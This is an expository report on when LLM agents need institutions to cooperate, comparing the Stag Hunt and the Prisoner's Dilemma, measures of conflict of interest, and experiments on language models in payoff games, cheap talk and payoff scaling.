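# When AI agents need institutions to cooperate: conflict of interest from the Stag Hunt to the Prisoner's Dilemma

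## The games, the agents and what counts as an institution

In research on cooperation between AI agents, an agent is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that has its own goal and chooses actions. Researchers study situations in which two or more agents could all do better by acting together than by acting separately. Some groups of agents cooperate as soon as they can exchange messages, while others keep working against each other until something external, such as an enforceable contract or a penalty, changes their situation. A common explanation for the difference is conflict of interest, the extent to which what is best for an individual agent differs from what is best for the group.

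Two agents handle orders for two trading firms. A better ordering system has come out, but it works only if both firms use it, and the agents agree to switch on Monday. Switching together is best for both, so each has good reason to keep the agreement as long as it expects the other to. The only danger is switching alone and losing the day's orders. The same two agents also share a database that slows down under heavy use, and they agree to limit their queries. Here each agent does better by flooding the database, whether or not the other keeps to the limit. If the other floods it, an agent that holds back gets almost nothing.

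This report examines the claim that talk is enough for agents to cooperate in the Stag Hunt, but that they need an institution in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Game theory gives a reason to expect this, but only experiments can show whether language models behave this way.

### Payoffs, best replies and equilibria

In a two-player game where each side can cooperate or defect, each player has four possible payoffs. R (reward) is what a player gets when both cooperate, T (temptation) is what it gets when it alone defects, S (sucker) is what it gets when it alone cooperates, and P (punishment) is what it gets when both defect. The table below shows the payoffs for the ordering system, with the row agent's payoff first in each cell. The numbers come from Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure* (2004), where they are the payoffs for two hunters.

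| | Other switches | Other stays |
|---|---|---|
| **Switch** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Stay** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

And here is the database, with the numbers that Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put to six language models.

| | Other limits | Other floods |
|---|---|---|
| **Limit** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Flood** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. For the ordering system, the best reply to switching is to switch (a payoff of 4 rather than 3), and the best reply to staying is to stay (3 rather than 0). For the database, flooding is always the best reply. It yields 3 rather than 2 if the other agent limits its queries, and 1 rather than 0 if the other agent floods. An action is strictly dominant if it yields a higher payoff than the alternative whatever the other agent does.

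A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. The ordering system has two equilibria, one in which both agents switch and one in which both stay. The database has only one, in which both agents flood it, although both would prefer the outcome in which both hold back.

An agent's best action therefore depends on its beliefs about the other agent only in the first table. Skyrms points out that a hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to choose either action will play safe. With the payoffs above, the risky action then brings 2 on average and the safe one 3. A message that raises the hunter's confidence in the other can change that choice. In the second table, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the argument for defecting requires only that each player know its own payoffs. Even a sincere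 promise from the other player therefore doesn't change the best action.

### Five games and a crowd

We can classify the standard games by whether defecting gives a player a higher payoff than cooperating, both when the other player cooperates (T > R) and when the other player defects (P > S).

| Game | Ordering | Best reply to a cooperator | Best reply to a defector | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
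| Harmony | R > S > T > P | Cooperate | Cooperate | Two agents use the same code, and each repair repays whoever makes it |
| Stag Hunt | R > T ≥ P > S | Cooperate | Defect | Two hunters can take a deer together or a hare each alone |
| Chicken (or Snowdrift) | T > R > S > P | Defect | Cooperate | Two drivers head for each other, and each wants the other to swerve |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | Defect | Defect | Two prisoners each gain by confessing, whatever the other does |

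In both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's worst outcome is to cooperate while the other player defects. The games differ only in the best response to a partner who cooperates, which is to cooperate in the Stag Hunt and to defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The claim about talk and institutions depends on this difference.

The Stag Hunt comes from Rousseau, and Skyrms finds the same structure in Hume's example of two men in a rowboat, who move forward only if both row. The Prisoner's Dilemma dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times. The mathematician Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners to explain the game to psychologists.

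Battle of the Sexes does not fit the table, because neither of its actions is "cooperate". Two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Each person's payoff is 2 if they meet at that person's favourite place, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. Meeting at either place is an equilibrium. The players agree that they should meet but disagree about where, like two companies that want a shared standard but each prefer their own format.

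With more than two players, the usual dilemma is the public goods game. Each player has some money and may put it into a common pot, which grows by some factor and is then split equally among all players, whether or not they contributed. Tewolde and colleagues use three players with one point each and a factor of 1.5. A contributed point becomes 1.5 points, of which 0.5 goes back to the contributor, so a player who contributes always loses half a point by doing so. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5 points. If nobody does, each keeps 1. A lone free-rider gets 2, and a lone contributor gets 0.5. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the money is the dominant strategy, but every player is better off when all contribute than when nobody does.

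Larger groups also make cooperation harder in the Stag Hunt, but for a different reason. If the hunt fails unless everyone joins, each hunter has to trust all the others. Hume thought two neighbours could agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people could not.

### Where talk ends and an institution begins

Cheap talk is any message that binds nobody and leaves the payoffs unchanged. It can change what an agent believes about the other's plans. An institution is a rule or third party outside the agents that changes what they can do, what they know or the payoffs from their actions. Contracts, mediators, sanctions and reputation records are all institutions.

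In the database example, "I will keep to the limit" is cheap talk. After saying it, an agent with a restrained partner still gets 3 points for flooding and 2 for restraint. But if the database's owner fines any agent 2 points for flooding, flooding earns 1 point against a restrained partner and −1 against another flooder. Restraint still earns 2 and 0, so it becomes dominant.

An institution can also do less than that and still matter. Skyrms considers two players who meet repeatedly, with a 0.6 probability after each round that another will follow. Each player has two possible plans: always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then defect for good. The game lasts 2.5 rounds on average, so two conditional cooperators, who earn 2 a round, average 5 in total. A constant defector who meets a conditional cooperator earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average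 of 4.5, while the partner averages 1.5. Two constant defectors average 2.5 each. These payoffs make the game a Stag Hunt, since 5 > 4.5 > 2.5 > 1.5. Repetition doesn't guarantee cooperation, because defecting is still the best reply to a constant defector. But each player's best plan now depends on what they expect the other to do, and messages can influence that expectation.

The line between what counts as an institution and what doesn't needs the most care when it comes to information, because messages and reputation records can both inform an agent's decision. A message comes from a party with a stake in being believed, while a reputation record comes from an outside source and reports what an agent did. Because the agent's next partner can see the record, defecting now can also hurt the agent later.

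Researchers differ on whether cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages, counts as a cooperation mechanism. Tewolde and colleagues exclude it because defecting remains dominant whatever the players say. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) include it in *GT-HarmBench* as one of five mechanisms, alongside contracts, penalties, side payments and mediators. An average gain "from mechanisms" may therefore include the effect of talk in one study but not in another.

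The word "mediator" also needs caution because it has two meanings. In the strict sense, a mediator is a third party that agents can let choose for them, and that follows a plan they know in advance. Tewolde and colleagues test this kind. Cobben and colleagues use the word for a trusted party that privately recommends an action to each player. This changes what the players know, so it is an institution, but a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma still gains by ignoring advice to cooperate.

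### From understanding to institutions

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) is an influential statement of the idea that different games call for different remedies. It lists four things that cooperation may require (understanding, communication, commitment and institutions) and illustrates them with payoff tables in which the easier remedies stop working one by one.

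To cooperate, agents first need to understand each other's preferences. Suppose two researchers are choosing between problems C and D. The first prefers C whatever the other does, because C is worth 1 to it if they work together and 0.5 if it works alone, while D is worth nothing. The second mainly wants to collaborate and gets 1 from either problem, provided they both work on it. If the second doesn't know the first's preferences, it may pick D, which leaves both worse off than if they had worked together. Once it knows them, it can predict that the first will choose C and choose C too, without any conversation.

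In the Stag Hunt, both hunters can know the full payoff table and still be unsure which of the two equilibria they will reach, so they need to communicate. A hunter who says "stag" is believable, because if the partner believes it and hunts stag, the speaker does best by hunting stag too.

Plain communication does not solve Chicken, because each driver wants to announce "I am going straight" and has a motive to act as though they had not heard the other say it. Dafoe and colleagues turn here to commitment. If one driver visibly makes it impossible for themselves to swerve, the other's only sensible response is to swerve.

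A simple commitment of this kind fails in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the other player can exploit anyone who is bound to cooperate. A conditional commitment, to cooperate if and only if the other player does, works but is hard for one agent to make alone. The institutions that can help are repeated dealings, a reputation that serves as collateral, a binding contract, and outside rewards or penalties that change the payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues use "institution" more broadly than the definition above, to include conventions such as which side of the road to drive on. A convention that consists only of shared expectations is closer to what agents can achieve by talking.

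In Chicken, defecting is not dominant, but the players' interests conflict enough to make their announcements suspect. Some games therefore fall between those where talk is enough and those where only an institution will do. The argument also assumes that players consistently pursue their payoffs. Dafoe and colleagues did not test experimentally whether real agents need each remedy in the games where the payoff tables imply they should.

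### How a language model plays a game

A language model on its own only produces text. To make it an agent, developers wrap it in a program called a harness. The harness builds the prompts, processes the answers and keeps track of what has happened so far (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*).

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) follows a typical procedure. A first prompt gives the model a setting, two actions labelled A and B, and the payoff table, but not the game's usual name. Each round begins with a reminder of earlier moves and scores. In the version with talk, each agent writes one sentence without seeing the other's, and the program then shows both sentences before either agent acts. Each model then answers A or B. A pair plays ten rounds without knowing how many there will be. Because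 models answer partly at random, a single game is weak evidence, so Lorè and colleagues ran 100 pairs for every combination of model, game, setting and talk or no talk, for a total of 19,200 pairs.

The prompt also sets the goal. Tewolde and colleagues tell each model to maximise its total points. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) similarly makes a player's own score its sole objective in a four-player Stag Hunt. Each player must broadcast one non-binding word to the group before acting. If all four hunt the stag, each gets 10 points; otherwise, stag hunters get 0 and hare hunters get 3.

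This instruction matters because a payoff table describes a dilemma only for an agent that cares solely about its own payoffs. Suppose a model gives its partner's points the same weight as its own. In the database game, it then values mutual restraint at 4, one-sided restraint by either player at 3, and mutual flooding at 2. Restraint is its better choice whatever its partner does, so the game is not a Prisoner's Dilemma for that model. A model that cooperates in one of these experiments may therefore have overcome a conflict of interest, or it may have cared enough about its partner's points that it faced no conflict.

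Wording can also change how models play. Cobben and colleagues wrote Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios as realistic stories about matters such as autonomous weapons, and models cooperated in 47 percent of cases on average. When given 490 of these games as payoffs with no story, the models chose defection, the equilibrium action, about 91 percent of the time. Models can recognise the game even under neutral labels. Tewolde and colleagues print the reasoning of a Gemini 3 Flash model that recognised "a classic Prisoner's Dilemma" from the numbers alone.

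Experimenters use such small, artificial games mainly because they can change the incentives and hold everything else constant. Lorè and colleagues use the same four payoffs, 5, 3, 1 and 0, in all four of their games and only rearrange them, so a difference in behaviour between the games cannot come from larger stakes. Small games are also few enough to survey. There are 144 distinct games with two players, two actions and no ties in the rankings, and only 12 if both players must face the same situation. Requiring the same situation removes differences of power and role, which Cobben and colleagues want to exclude so that they can study the choice itself.

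Real situations are often hard to match to a single payoff table. Cobben and colleagues used a language model to sort 1,612 entries from a public catalogue of AI risks by the games that might fit them. The model classified 604 entries as involving real strategic interaction between several parties, and those entries fitted three games each on average. An arms race, for example, may be a Prisoner's Dilemma if each side wants superiority, or a Stag Hunt if each would rather hold back and arms only out of fear. The same description covers both, so telling them apart requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs.

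## Measuring the conflict of interest in an interaction

A small change in the payoffs can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Deciding whether a group of agents needs an institution therefore requires knowing both which game they are playing and how close it is to the other. Researchers have proposed several measures of conflict of interest, which can give quite different results for the same game.

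To compare them, we vary only the lone defector's payoff (T), from 0.5 to 5, in the games below. Mutual cooperation always gives each agent 3 (R), mutual defection gives each agent 1 (P), and a lone cooperator gets 0 (S).

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, T |
| **Defect** | T, 0 | 1, 1 |

### The belief threshold

Suppose an agent thinks the other will cooperate with probability p. Cooperating then brings pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting brings pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating is better when

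p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

The left side is the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator, multiplied by the chance of meeting one. The right side is the cost of cooperating with a defector, multiplied by the chance of that. If R is greater than T, cooperating pays whenever p is above the belief threshold

p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

With the payoffs above, p* is 1/(4 − T). It is 0.29 at T = 0.5, 0.5 at T = 2 and 0.67 at T = 2.5. At T = 2.9 it is 0.91, so an agent has to be almost certain that its partner will cooperate, although both agents still prefer mutual cooperation to any other outcome. At T = 3 the threshold reaches 1, and an agent that is sure its partner will cooperate gains nothing by cooperating too. When T is above 3, R − T is negative, so no probability satisfies the inequality and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

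(Strictly, the game is a Stag Hunt only from T = 1 upwards, because the definition requires T to be at least P. Below that, each agent still does best by matching the other, so the same formula applies.)

The threshold shows how confident a message would have to make an agent that the other will cooperate. For the two trading firms' ordering system it is 0.75, so an agent that sees even odds of the other cooperating does better to defect. The threshold doesn't depend on how much the agents gain by cooperating. With R = 30, T = 29, P = 1 and S = 0 it is 0.5, the same as with R = 3 and T = 2, although mutual cooperation is now worth 29 points more than mutual defection instead of 2. Nor does it distinguish a mild Prisoner's Dilemma from a severe one, since neither has a threshold. It also assumes that an agent plays once and wants only to maximise its own average points.

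### Greed, fear and the value of cooperating

An agent may defect out of greed, to gain T − R by exploiting a cooperator, or out of fear, to avoid losing P − S to a defector. In our games fear is always 1, while greed rises from −2.5 at T = 0.5 to 2 at T = 5. The signs of these two numbers alone distinguish the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Chicken and Harmony. Evolutionary game theorists study how strategies spread through a population when successful players have more imitators or offspring. They call greed and fear the "gamble-intending" and "risk averting" dilemma strengths (*Game-environment feedback dynamics in growing population*, 2021).

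The sizes of greed and fear are harder to interpret. Both are 1 in the shared database, where R, T, S and P are 2, 3, 0 and 1, and both are 1 in our game at T = 4. Yet mutual cooperation improves on mutual defection by only 1 point in the database and by 2 points in our game. *Social efficiency deficit deciphers social dilemmas* (Arefin, Kabir and colleagues, 2020) therefore divides greed and fear by R − P, which makes both 1 for the database and 0.5 for our game at T = 4. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) applies the same idea by holding greed and fear at 1 and raising R − P to weaken the dilemma.

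A self-interested agent that plays once will defect in both games, however weak the dilemma. The ratio matters when we ask whether changing the game is worthwhile. A fine slightly above 1 point would make cooperation dominant in either game. But if running the scheme took 1.5 points from each agent, it would leave the agents better off at T = 4 and worse off in the database game.

Arefin and colleagues also propose the social efficiency deficit, a measure that extends to more complicated interactions. It is the average payoff in the best outcome for the group minus the average payoff in the equilibrium that evolution leads to. In our Prisoner's Dilemmas, the deficit is 3 − 1 = 2 whether T is 3.1 or 5, so it measures how much the group could gain rather than how strongly each agent is drawn away from cooperating. The deficit grows when T rises above 6, because two agents that took turns exploiting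 each other would then do better than two that always cooperated. Rapoport and Chammah, who ran a large set of Prisoner's Dilemma experiments in the 1960s, excluded such games by requiring 2R to exceed T + S.

Their own index is (R − P)/(T − S), and a higher value should mean more cooperation. It is 0.5 at T = 4, 0.4 at T = 5 and 0.33 for the database. Since T − S is the sum of greed, fear and R − P, the index depends only on the total of greed and fear for a given R − P. With R = 4, T = 5, P = 2 and S = 0, greed is 1 and fear is 2, the reverse of our game at T = 5, but the index is still 0.4. Reassurance about the partner would have different effects in these two games, because an agent sure of its partner's cooperation still gains 2 points by defecting in our game and only 1 in the other. The index has no clear meaning outside the Prisoner's Dilemma.

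### Correlation between payoffs

Another approach is to calculate the correlation between the two players' payoffs across all outcomes. *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games* (Zizzo, 2004) calls this correlation game harmony. It is 1 when the players' interests coincide completely and −1 when one player's gain is always the other's loss. It works with any number of actions, and with more than two players if we average the correlations over all pairs. Changing the units of either player's payoffs doesn't change it.

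In our game at T = 2, the row player's payoffs in the four outcomes are 3, 0, 2 and 1, and the column player's are 3, 2, 0 and 1. Each player's payoffs have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 1.25. The covariance between them is 0.25, so the correlation is 0.25/1.25 = 0.20. The table compares this correlation with the other measures.

| T | Game | Greed | Belief threshold | Rapoport and Chammah's index | Payoff correlation | Dilemma strength (greed, fear) |
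|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Matching is best | −2.5 | 0.29 | – | 0.95 | −1.25, 0.5 |
| 2 | Stag Hunt | −1 | 0.50 | – | 0.20 | −0.5, 0.5 |
| 2.5 | Stag Hunt | −0.5 | 0.67 | – | −0.10 | −0.25, 0.5 |
| 3 | Border | 0 | 1 | – | −0.33 | 0, 0.5 |
| 4 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 1 | None | 0.50 | −0.60 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 5 | Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | None | 0.40 | −0.69 | 1, 0.5 |

Payoff correlation has predicted human cooperation well. Zizzo reports that harmony measures correlated above 0.8 with average cooperation rates in an experiment on well-known games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, and above 0.55 in an experiment with random games. The simple correlation also explains about 80 percent of the variation in Rapoport and Chammah's data. In *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, Zizzo and Tan broke down results from Oxford and Frankfurt (Oder) more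 finely and explained about half the variation in average cooperation.

This measure is less useful as a guide to remedies, because it doesn't mark the point at T = 3 where the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. It falls below zero at about T = 2.3, well inside the Stag Hunt. At T = 2.5 it is −0.10, the same as in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 10, T = 10.5, P = 0.5 and S = 0. Yet an agent in that Stag Hunt should cooperate if it is more than two-thirds sure its partner will, while an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma gains half a point by defecting, whatever it expects its partner to do.

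We could correlate the rankings of the outcomes instead of the payoffs. This gives 0.2 for every T between 1 and 3 and −0.8 for every T above 3, so it marks the border between the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. But it is the same at T = 3.1 as at T = 5, and it is 0.2 for Chicken as well as the Stag Hunt. *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate* (2025) uses a rank correlation to map where two debaters might cooperate, after removing dominated strategies. The index is then undefined wherever a single dominant strategy remains, as it always does in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

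*Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, which splits any game into a part in which the players' interests are aligned and a part in which they are opposed. The aligned part is a potential game, meaning that we can give every outcome a single number, its potential, that goes up whenever a player gains by switching actions. But the Prisoner's Dilemma is itself a potential game. At T = 5 we can assign 0 to mutual cooperation, 2 to the outcomes in which only one agent defects and 3 to mutual defection, and each increase equals what the agent that switches to defection gains. Both agents' incentives therefore point towards mutual defection, which leaves them worse off than mutual cooperation, so incentives can be aligned in this technical sense even when acting on them is bad for the group.

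### Disagreement over which agreement to make

In all the games so far, the obvious agreement is for both agents to cooperate, and the difficulty is getting them to keep to it. In Battle of the Sexes, the difficulty is reaching an agreement, because each person prefers a different meeting place. Both would keep to either place once they had settled on it.

*Stubbornness, Power, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games with Multiple Equilibria* (Hausken, 2007) explains and criticises a measure of this kind of conflict that Robert Axelrod proposed in 1970. Each player can demand any payoff between what they get without an agreement and the best they could hope for. The index is the share of these joint demands that the players cannot satisfy together. With two possible agreements, the index is the product of two fractions, one for each player. Each fraction is what the player loses by accepting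 the other's favourite agreement instead of their own, divided by what the player gains from their own favourite over no agreement. In Battle of the Sexes with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0, this is (1/2) × (1/2) = 0.25. When Hausken uses the ranks 1 to 4 as payoffs, the index is 1/9 for Battle of the Sexes and 4/9 for Chicken, where a player loses more by giving way.

In our own games, with mutual defection as the outcome if talks fail, the index is 0 up to T = 3, 0.56 at T = 4 and 0.75 at T = 5. It therefore shows no conflict in the Stag Hunt, though two agents may still both defect out of fear. Its high value at T = 5 comes from a payoff of 5 that no partner would agree to provide, since the partner would get 0. Hausken similarly objects that payoffs players can never obtain together shouldn't affect the measure.

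Hausken also disagrees with Axelrod about how conflict changes when players lose less by failing to agree. Axelrod's index for Battle of the Sexes would rise from 0.25 to 0.44 if players who failed to coordinate each got 0.5 instead of 0, because they could hold out longer with less to lose. Hausken argues that conflict should fall, because a player has more reason to insist when the other has a lot to lose and is likely to give in. But Hausken's alternative index takes its maximum value in every symmetric game of this type, whether the players disagree over a penny or a trillion dollars. An experiment in *Disagreement in Bargaining* (Malouf and Roth, 1981) partly supports Axelrod's index, which predicted well how long people took to agree but poorly how often they failed to.

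A single scale from Stag Hunt to Prisoner's Dilemma cannot represent both the temptation to break an agreement and disagreement over which agreement to make. Such a scale orders interactions by how much an agent gains from breaking an agreement. In Battle of the Sexes an agent always loses by breaking one, so the game would sit at the Stag Hunt end. Payoff correlation also puts it there, at 0.64, the same as our game at T = 1.3. But in our game both agents have the same favourite outcome and need only trust each other, while in Battle of the Sexes one of them has to accept second best. If we moved Battle of the Sexes to the Prisoner's Dilemma end because its agents disagree, we would wrongly conclude that they need penalties for breaking agreements.

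A simple "conflict" label groups together games whose players face different problems. Rapoport and Guyer's 1966 catalogue contains 78 two-player games, treating games that differ only by swapping the players as the same game. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (2019) divides them into 21 no-conflict games, in which both players have the same favourite outcome, and 57 conflict games. The Stag Hunt is a no-conflict game, while the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken and Battle of the Sexes are all conflict games.

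Many real interactions involve both. Suppose the two trading agents must divide the database's capacity, and each wants 60 percent of it. They first have to agree who gets the larger share, and afterwards each is tempted to exceed its limit. A penalty for exceeding the limit would help with that temptation but would not settle who gets the larger share. Measuring the conflict of interest therefore requires estimating both how much each agent gains by breaking the likely agreement and how much each loses by accepting the agreement the other prefers.

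### Groups and the private return

In a public goods game, the most useful measure of the conflict of interest is the private return, the amount a contributor gets back for each point it contributes. If the pot is multiplied by r and shared equally among N players, the private return is r/N. An agent loses points by contributing whenever r/N is below 1, and the group gains whenever r is above 1. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, the private return is 0.5.

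*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy et al., 2025) varied the private return in groups of three language models. Each model could contribute 10 points or nothing.

| Factor r | Private return | Net cost to the contributor | Gain to each agent if all contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.37 | 6.33 | 1 |
| 2.0 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 10 |
| 2.9 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 19 |

All three games are social dilemmas with the same dominant strategy, but the conflict is far stronger in the first. The cost of contributing doesn't depend on what the others do, so greed and fear are equal. Arefin and colleagues point out that raising the factor above the number of players removes the dilemma. The dilemma remains if only the contribution is raised, because the cost and the benefit grow in the same proportion.

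The private return also shows the effect of group size. If the factor stays at 1.5 while the group grows from 3 to 30, the private return falls from 0.5 to 0.05, and the temptation to keep one's points increases. If the factor instead grows in proportion to the group, the private return stays at 0.5, and contributing a point costs the same as before.

Other group interactions need more than one number. In a symmetric three-player game, a cooperator or a defector may have zero, one or two cooperating partners, so there are six payoffs. *Drivers of cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks* notes that extending the Prisoner's Dilemma to this case is not trivial. Among other conditions, defecting must give a higher payoff than cooperating for each number of cooperating partners. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* defines a social dilemma for any number of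 agents. Each agent must do better by defecting, the group's total must be higher when an agent cooperates whatever the others do, and every agent must prefer universal cooperation to universal defection.

The four-player Stag Hunt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* fails the first of these conditions. Compared with hunting stag, hunting hare earns an agent 7 points less if the other three all hunt stag, and 3 points more otherwise. The agent should therefore hunt stag if the probability that all three others do so is above 0.3. If the others choose independently and are all equally likely to hunt stag, each must do so with a probability of at least 0.67. With nine others, the required probability rises to 0.87.

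### Unknown payoffs and other goals

Outside an experiment, the investigator has to estimate the payoffs. If R, P and S are as above but T could be anywhere between 2 and 4, the game could be anything from a Stag Hunt with a threshold of 0.5 to a Prisoner's Dilemma, which has no threshold. Reporting a single index would hide this uncertainty. It is more useful to report that the range includes T = 3, where the game changes from one to the other. The next step is then to estimate more precisely what a lone defector gains.

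Even when the payoffs are known, an agent may care about the other agent's payoff as well as its own. Zizzo represents this by adding a fraction of the other agent's payoff to each agent's own. Suppose both agents use a weight of 0.3. At T = 3.5, the four values R, T, S and P become 3.9, 3.5, 1.05 and 1.3, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a Stag Hunt. At T = 5, they become 3.9, 5, 1.5 and 1.3, which is Chicken. With the same weight, the agents need reassurance that the other will cooperate in the first game and a way to decide who gives way in the second. Zizzo proves that, with a large enough weight, the outcome with the highest total payoff is always an equilibrium.

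The weight can also be negative. Between 1959 and 1962, the psychologists Alvin Scodel, J. Sayer Minas and colleagues ran some of the earliest laboratory games, which *Cooperation Collapse in the Harmony Game* revisits. People often gave up points to make their opponent lose more, even in a Harmony game, where cooperating was best for each player and for the pair. An agent that wants only to finish ahead of its partner would defect in our game at T = 2 whatever it expected its partner to do, so no message about intentions would change its choice.

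With language models, a few words in the prompt can affect cooperation more than the payoffs do. In *NetworkGames*, Qiu (2025) used the same payoffs as ours at T = 5 and gave copies of a small Llama model 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. In 20-round games between pairs, the "Thinking" types cooperated 22 percent of the time and the "Feeling" types 76 percent, although every measure of conflict calculated from the payoffs was the same for both.

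### Rescaling the payoffs

Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number should not change the choices of a player who wants to maximise points, because the best replies, the belief threshold, the payoff correlation and the other ratios above stay the same. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this holds for language models.

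In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two suspects under interrogation each want to minimise their penalty. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets 10. Greed is therefore 2 and fear is 4. The researchers multiplied these penalties by each of ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Five models each played against a copy of themselves for ten rounds, without communicating, in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. Each agent's prompt also described it as either cooperative or selfish. The experiment included 10,000 games and 200,000 decisions.

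| Model | Lowest cooperation at any scale | Highest cooperation at any scale |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The highest and lowest of ten rates would differ somewhat by chance. To account for this, Han and colleagues shuffled the scale labels 2,000 times. For every model, shuffling almost never produced a spread as large as the real one. The direction of change also differed between models. Grok and GPT cooperated more at larger scales, Qwen cooperated slightly less, and Claude's cooperation dipped at fractional scales before recovering. Averaged over all five models, cooperation varied by only 15 percentage points, less than for three of the models individually.

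At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when their personality instructions described them as selfish than when the instructions described them as cooperative. The pattern reversed at larger scales for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen and Grok. Han and colleagues could not determine why. One untested possibility is that some models take a "cooperative" suspect in an interrogation story to be one who helps the police.

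The effect of scale also depended on the language, and was largest in English for four of the five models. Comparisons between languages are unreliable, though, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts describe the numbers as penalties and then ask the agent to maximise its reward. An agent that took the numbers for rewards would do better with the option counted as cooperation whatever the other player did, getting 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. This flaw doesn't explain the effect of scale within a language, where the wording stayed the same.

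Han and colleagues suggest several explanations. The story and the personality instructions stay the same as the penalties change, so they may influence the models more when the penalties are small. Models may process fractions differently from whole numbers, which would fit the finding that the largest changes were concentrated at the small scales. Differences in companies' training methods may also contribute, and models may have learned from text a distorted version of how people respond to higher stakes. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also did not include a version that describes the outcomes only as best, second best and so on, which would show whether the numbers themselves affect the models' choices.

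These results complicate any experiment that varies the conflict of interest by changing the payoffs. Raising T from 2 to 5 turns a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma, but it also changes the numbers a model reads, and either change could make the model cooperate less. To help separate the two, the experimenter can repeat both games with all payoffs multiplied by 0.1, 10 and 100. A drop in cooperation at every scale is much better evidence that the model is responding to the conflict than a drop at only one scale.

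## Judging in advance whether talk can be enough

Once we have estimated the payoffs, we can work out how credible a promise to cooperate would be before any agent makes one. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes two properties that make a message credible. A message is self-committing if the sender does best by carrying it out whenever the receiver believes it. It is self-signalling if the sender wants the receiver to believe it when it is true and not when it is false.

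A trading agent's message "I will switch on Monday" is self-committing, because if the other agent believes it and switches too, the sender gets 4 by switching and 3 by staying. A sender that secretly plans to stay gains nothing by lying, since it gets 3 whatever the other agent does. The message "I will limit my queries" is not self-committing, because flooding the database is the sender's best reply even to a partner that believes it. The sender also has a reason to lie, because it wants its partner to hold back whatever it plans to do itself.

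### Where a promise loses its credibility

The table applies both tests to the message "I will cooperate" in the games from the previous section, where R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

| T | Payoff to a defecting sender if the partner cooperates | Payoff to a defecting sender if the partner defects | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | Yes | No |
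| 2.9 | 2.9 | 1 | Yes | No |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | No | No |

A sender that plans to cooperate always wants its partner to believe its promise, because it then gets 3 instead of 0. The promise is therefore self-signalling only if a sender that plans to defect doesn't want to be believed. At T = 0.5 it doesn't, because a defector gets 0.5 if its partner cooperates and 1 if its partner defects. Once T is above 1, a defector also gains from its partner's cooperation, so it has a reason to make the same promise as an honest sender.

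The message stays self-committing until T reaches 3, where the Stag Hunt becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a Stag Hunt, the message is therefore self-committing but not self-signalling, unless T equals P. So whether talk is enough in the Stag Hunt depends on whether it is enough for a message to be self-committing.

### Aumann's argument

In his 1990 paper *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing*, the game theorist Robert Aumann argued that an agreement to hunt stag is not self-enforcing. In his game, each player gets 9 if both hunt stag and 7 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter gets 8 and the stag hunter gets 0. A player should hunt stag only if the probability that the other will do so is above 0.875.

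A cautious player who has decided to hunt hare gets 8 if the other hunts stag and 7 otherwise, and so wants the other to hunt stag. A player who intends to hunt stag wants the same. Both will therefore say "I will hunt stag", and a listener cannot tell them apart. The message shows only what the speaker wants the listener to do, which the listener already knew from the payoffs. A listener who was not 87.5 percent confident before the conversation that the speaker would hunt stag has no reason to be that confident afterwards. Aumann concluded that even an agreement between the two players "conveys no information about what the players will do".

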